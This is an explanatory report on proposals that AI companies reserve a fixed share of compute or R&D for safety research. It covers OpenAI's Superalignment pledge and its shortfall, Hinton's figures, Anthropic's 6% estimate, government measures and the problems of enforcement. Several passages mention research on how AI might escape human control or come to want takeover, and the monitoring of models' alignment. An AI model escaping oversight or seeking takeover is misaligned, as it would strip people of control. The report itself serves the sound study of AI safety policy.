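OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power, which is different from a fifth of its research budget. A research budget includes salaries, which the pledge left out, and a fifth of the budget would have grown with it, while the pledged amount was fixed. But OpenAI also used its computing power to run ChatGPT. If only half of the total went to research in 2023, the pledge equaled 40% of the computing power used for research, so at the start it may have been more generous than it sounded.

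The 20% also had a narrow purpose. OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models. That existing work could count toward the third that Bengio and colleagues asked for, but would not count toward the 20%.

Kahn reported in Fortune on 21 May 2024 that the team's computing budget never came close to 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. The team got a much smaller allocation through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly process for dividing up chips. It could ask for more between reviews, but the company's leaders routinely refused. OpenAI had just disbanded the team of about 25 after Sutskever and Leike left.

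Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike had written on X, under his own name, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and five of the sources supported his account. They said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning.

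OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him, wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work", and described a plan that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Kahn quotes nothing from them about the 20%.

OpenAI could have argued that chips other teams used for the same purpose counted, since it had promised the computing power to the problem and not only to the team, and had said it expected many teams to contribute. The four years also don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI would still have time if the promise is read as allowing most of the computing power to come near the end. The promise gets easier to keep every year, because the base is fixed while OpenAI's computing power grows. It was hardest to keep in the first year, when the team asked for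 chips and didn't get them.

### From budgets to computing power

In *The Coming Wave*, published a month before the one-third call, Suleyman proposed a law requiring companies to spend at least a set percentage of their R&D budgets on safety. The percentage may be 20%, but searches found no quotation that confirms it, and the lines that Issues in Science and Technology quotes from the same recommendation contain no number. A 20% minimum would allow a capabilities-to-safety ratio of up to 4:1, compared with 2:1 under the one-third call. Suleyman's proposal would still be stronger in one respect, because companies would be legally required to follow it.

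Hinton switched to expressing the safety share in computing power. In June 2024 he told a Canadian television interviewer that companies should spend 20% to 30% of their computing resources on studying how AI might escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*. In April 2025 he said the share should be "like a third", according to CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. He probably hadn't raised his figure much, if at all. "Like a third" is loose, and the BNN Bloomberg article rounds his 20% to 30% up to "roughly a third".

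Neither report explains why Hinton switched units. The collapse of the Superalignment team may have influenced him. In the 2024 interview, a few weeks later, he said that Sutskever, his former student, had wanted "significant resources" for safety. The team had salaries but not enough chips, so a budget target wouldn't necessarily have helped it.

The same fraction can be a much bigger demand under the new unit, because companies use much of their computing power to serve customers. The table starts from Gan's split of 50% for capabilities, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. It assumes customers keep their 45% and all the extra computing power for safety comes from capabilities research.

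| Demand | Safety | Capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of research computing power | 18.3% | 36.7% | 2:1 |
| 20% of all computing power (Hinton, 2024, low end) | 20% | 35% | 1.75:1 |
| 25% of all computing power (ptd, 2026) | 25% | 30% | 1.2:1 |
| 30% of all computing power (Hinton, 2024, high end) | 30% | 25% | 0.83:1 |
| A third of all computing power (Hinton, 2025) | 33.3% | 21.7% | 0.65:1 |

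Under these assumptions, Hinton's 2025 figure of "a third" would give safety about one and a half times as much computing power as capabilities, which few people who heard it on television would have guessed. He may have meant a third of the computing power companies use for research, in which case the first row applies.

A share of computing power also leaves out some safety efforts, such as mathematical work on alignment done by hand and grants to university groups with only a few chips. Public funders have little computing power to divide, so Hinton's version applies almost entirely to companies.

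Hinton didn't expect companies to set aside this much voluntarily. He told BNN Bloomberg he was "not sure they would object" if the law required it of all of them, because it would be equally difficult for everyone. The economists' race models follow the same reasoning.

His later statements put less emphasis on shares. When asked in December 2025 what people should do at once, he answered "Put far more resources into AI safety" and named no fraction (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). He also suggested that each country set up a research institute with access to its best AI. The institutes could test ways to stop AI from wanting to take over, then share what worked without revealing how their most capable systems were built.

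By October 2026 Hinton was saying that companies should have to show a frontier model is safe before they release it, as drug makers do with new medicines, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese report on one of his interviews. He thought there might be only a year or two left to prepare. The same month he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026). A test like the one for medicines wouldn't measure the share of computing power a company spends on safety, so a company that spent 5% might pass while one that spent 50% failed.

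### What companies disclose

After Hinton's April 2025 interview, CBS News asked the AI companies it had mentioned how much of their computing power went to safety research. All of them said safety was important, but none gave a number.

Anthropic has since estimated that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026, according to Gan. If all the rest went to capabilities, the ratio of capabilities to safety was about 16:1. Safety's share of Anthropic's total computing power would be lower, because the company also uses some to serve customers. If research uses 70% of the total, for example, safety gets about 4%.

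The estimate is a weak basis for a yearly figure. Employees labeled the week's work as best they could, and a single large training run or safety experiment could make one week very different from the next. Anthropic doesn't normally keep such records. In its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, it describes its chips as one pool that it plans "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

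Even so, the estimate suggests that the computing power companies use for safety is too large to ignore. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on R&D in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. If 6% of that went to safety, it would be about $584 million in six months. That is almost as much as the estimated $593 million it would cost to employ everyone in McAleese's and Olson's counts for a year, so ratios that leave out computing power could greatly overstate the imbalance between capabilities and safety. Anthropic would still fall far short of the call to spend one-third of R&D on safety, which would require about $3.25 billion over the same six months.

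Some safety costs wouldn't appear in any such share. Anthropic's registration statement also reports that the company has delayed releases and initially limited who could use new models, so that safety measures could keep up. A delay can cost a lot of revenue without using any computing power for safety research.

Companies tend to describe their safety practices in more detail than the resources behind them. On its page about voluntary commitments, for example, Anthropic explains how it monitors the use of its models, pays people who find vulnerabilities and takes reports of other problems. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) found 80 relevant papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, and sorted them into nine approaches. This gives a good picture of which problems the companies worked on, but not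 of how much they spent.

### What governments did instead

The searches for a legal minimum were not exhaustive and could easily have missed a national research program that reserves a fixed percentage for safety. Gan's paper is some further evidence that such rules are rare or don't exist, since its brief history of earlier commitments names OpenAI's pledge and the one-third call, neither of which came from a government.

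Governments have adopted other kinds of policy. Belfield (2025) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that by mid-2025 frontier AI regulation was official policy in the United States, China, the EU and Britain. The examples were American executive action and state bills, China's rules on generative AI, the EU AI Act and Britain's AI Safety Institute. Britain and Canada each gave a public safety institute a fixed sum, which, unlike a percentage, shrinks relative to the industry whenever companies spend more.

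In the United States, most of the activity in 2026 concerned testing and oversight. On 1 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules the next day (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Transformer judged it the most serious AI safety bill so far, but reported that people who work on AI safety disagreed about whether it went far enough.

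The heads of two leading companies also had plans, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarized in July. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded, federally supervised standards body that would begin with voluntary reviews of new models. Altman wanted a US-led international forum to certify companies and countries. Critics feared that certification would be much harder for startups than for big companies. A minimum safety share would have less of this problem because smaller companies would owe less, though they would still have to pay for an audit.

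The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, came closest to a joint commitment by the industry. Six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. Each company's staff would make sure the controls worked, independent auditors would check them, and a board committee would oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord sets aside no computing power for safety research.

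Proposals for a legal minimum came from outside government. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The employees included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", left open what companies should do with the chips a slowdown would free.

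The AI Futures Project suggested an answer about a week later. In one of its options, the law would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. These figures are only examples, but they imply a large change. Capabilities research would get at most the remaining 5%, a capabilities-to-safety ratio of 0.2:1. The proposal's projections assume that some of the safety research would also advance capabilities, by as much as spending another 5% of computing power on capabilities research would. Counting that raises the ratio to 0.4:1.

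IFP, a Washington think tank, proposed that the government decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research were too dangerous. If companies did such research, the government would give them incentives to move resources into other uses, such as new applications, safety research or making society more resilient.

The AI Futures Project would prefer a limit on risk itself to a required safety share. The limit might be a less than 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors. A company could then go faster if it found a safer way to build its models. But the project admits that companies would put pressure on the assessors, and that a hostile government could use their judgments against a company it disliked. A required percentage would be cruder but would apply equally to every company.

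### What enforcement would take

A law requiring a safety share would first have to define safety research. Delaney and Guest counted work on AI systems that are "unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks". That definition excludes most work on bias, which the call for a one-third share includes. OpenAI's 20% pledge covered a narrower range of work than either.

The law would also have to define which companies it covered and what total the percentage applied to. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that frontier AI regulation in general could cover any company that spends more than a set amount on AI R&D or computing power each year. Regulators would need a standard way to measure that spending, and they could use the same measurement as the total for a safety share.

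OpenAI's pledge shows why the period matters. A company that must reach 25% over four years can put off almost all the work until the end, when it may already have built the models that the research was supposed to make safe. A quarterly minimum would prevent that, but it would have to allow for large experiments, which might use a year's worth of safety computing power in a few weeks.

Auditors would then need records that companies don't yet keep. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, Gan notes, but it is much harder to tell whether a training run is for safety or capabilities. Small changes in labeling could have a big effect. If Anthropic's employees had labeled as safety 5% of the computing power used for their other research, the company's estimate would have been 10.7% instead of 6%.

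For research that serves both safety and capabilities, the AI Futures Project proposes a rule that doesn't depend on what the research is for. Companies would have to publish the results of everything they did with the safety share, along with most of the code. A company that used the share for capabilities research would pay the whole cost but share the benefits with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. Companies could also donate the computing power to outside nonprofits.

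The minimum would start at around 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies wasted all of it on capabilities. Researchers could ask auditors for permission to keep certain details secret, such as a model's architecture, but the auditors would make sure any advance in capabilities was disclosed. Once the system was producing safety research without too much progress on capabilities, the government could raise the minimum to 25%.

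The main disadvantage is that companies wouldn't want to use their newest methods in research they had to publish. Their safety teams might study older or simpler systems instead, and their findings might not apply to the most capable ones. As an alternative, the AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could examine unpublished research, estimate how much it would help the company's own models, and adjust the minimum accordingly. That would protect secrets, but it would require the hard judgments that publication was meant to avoid.

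Publication also does not prevent safety research from speeding up the whole industry. Work like InstructGPT could count as safety research under a publication rule even if it helped every developer make more capable models.
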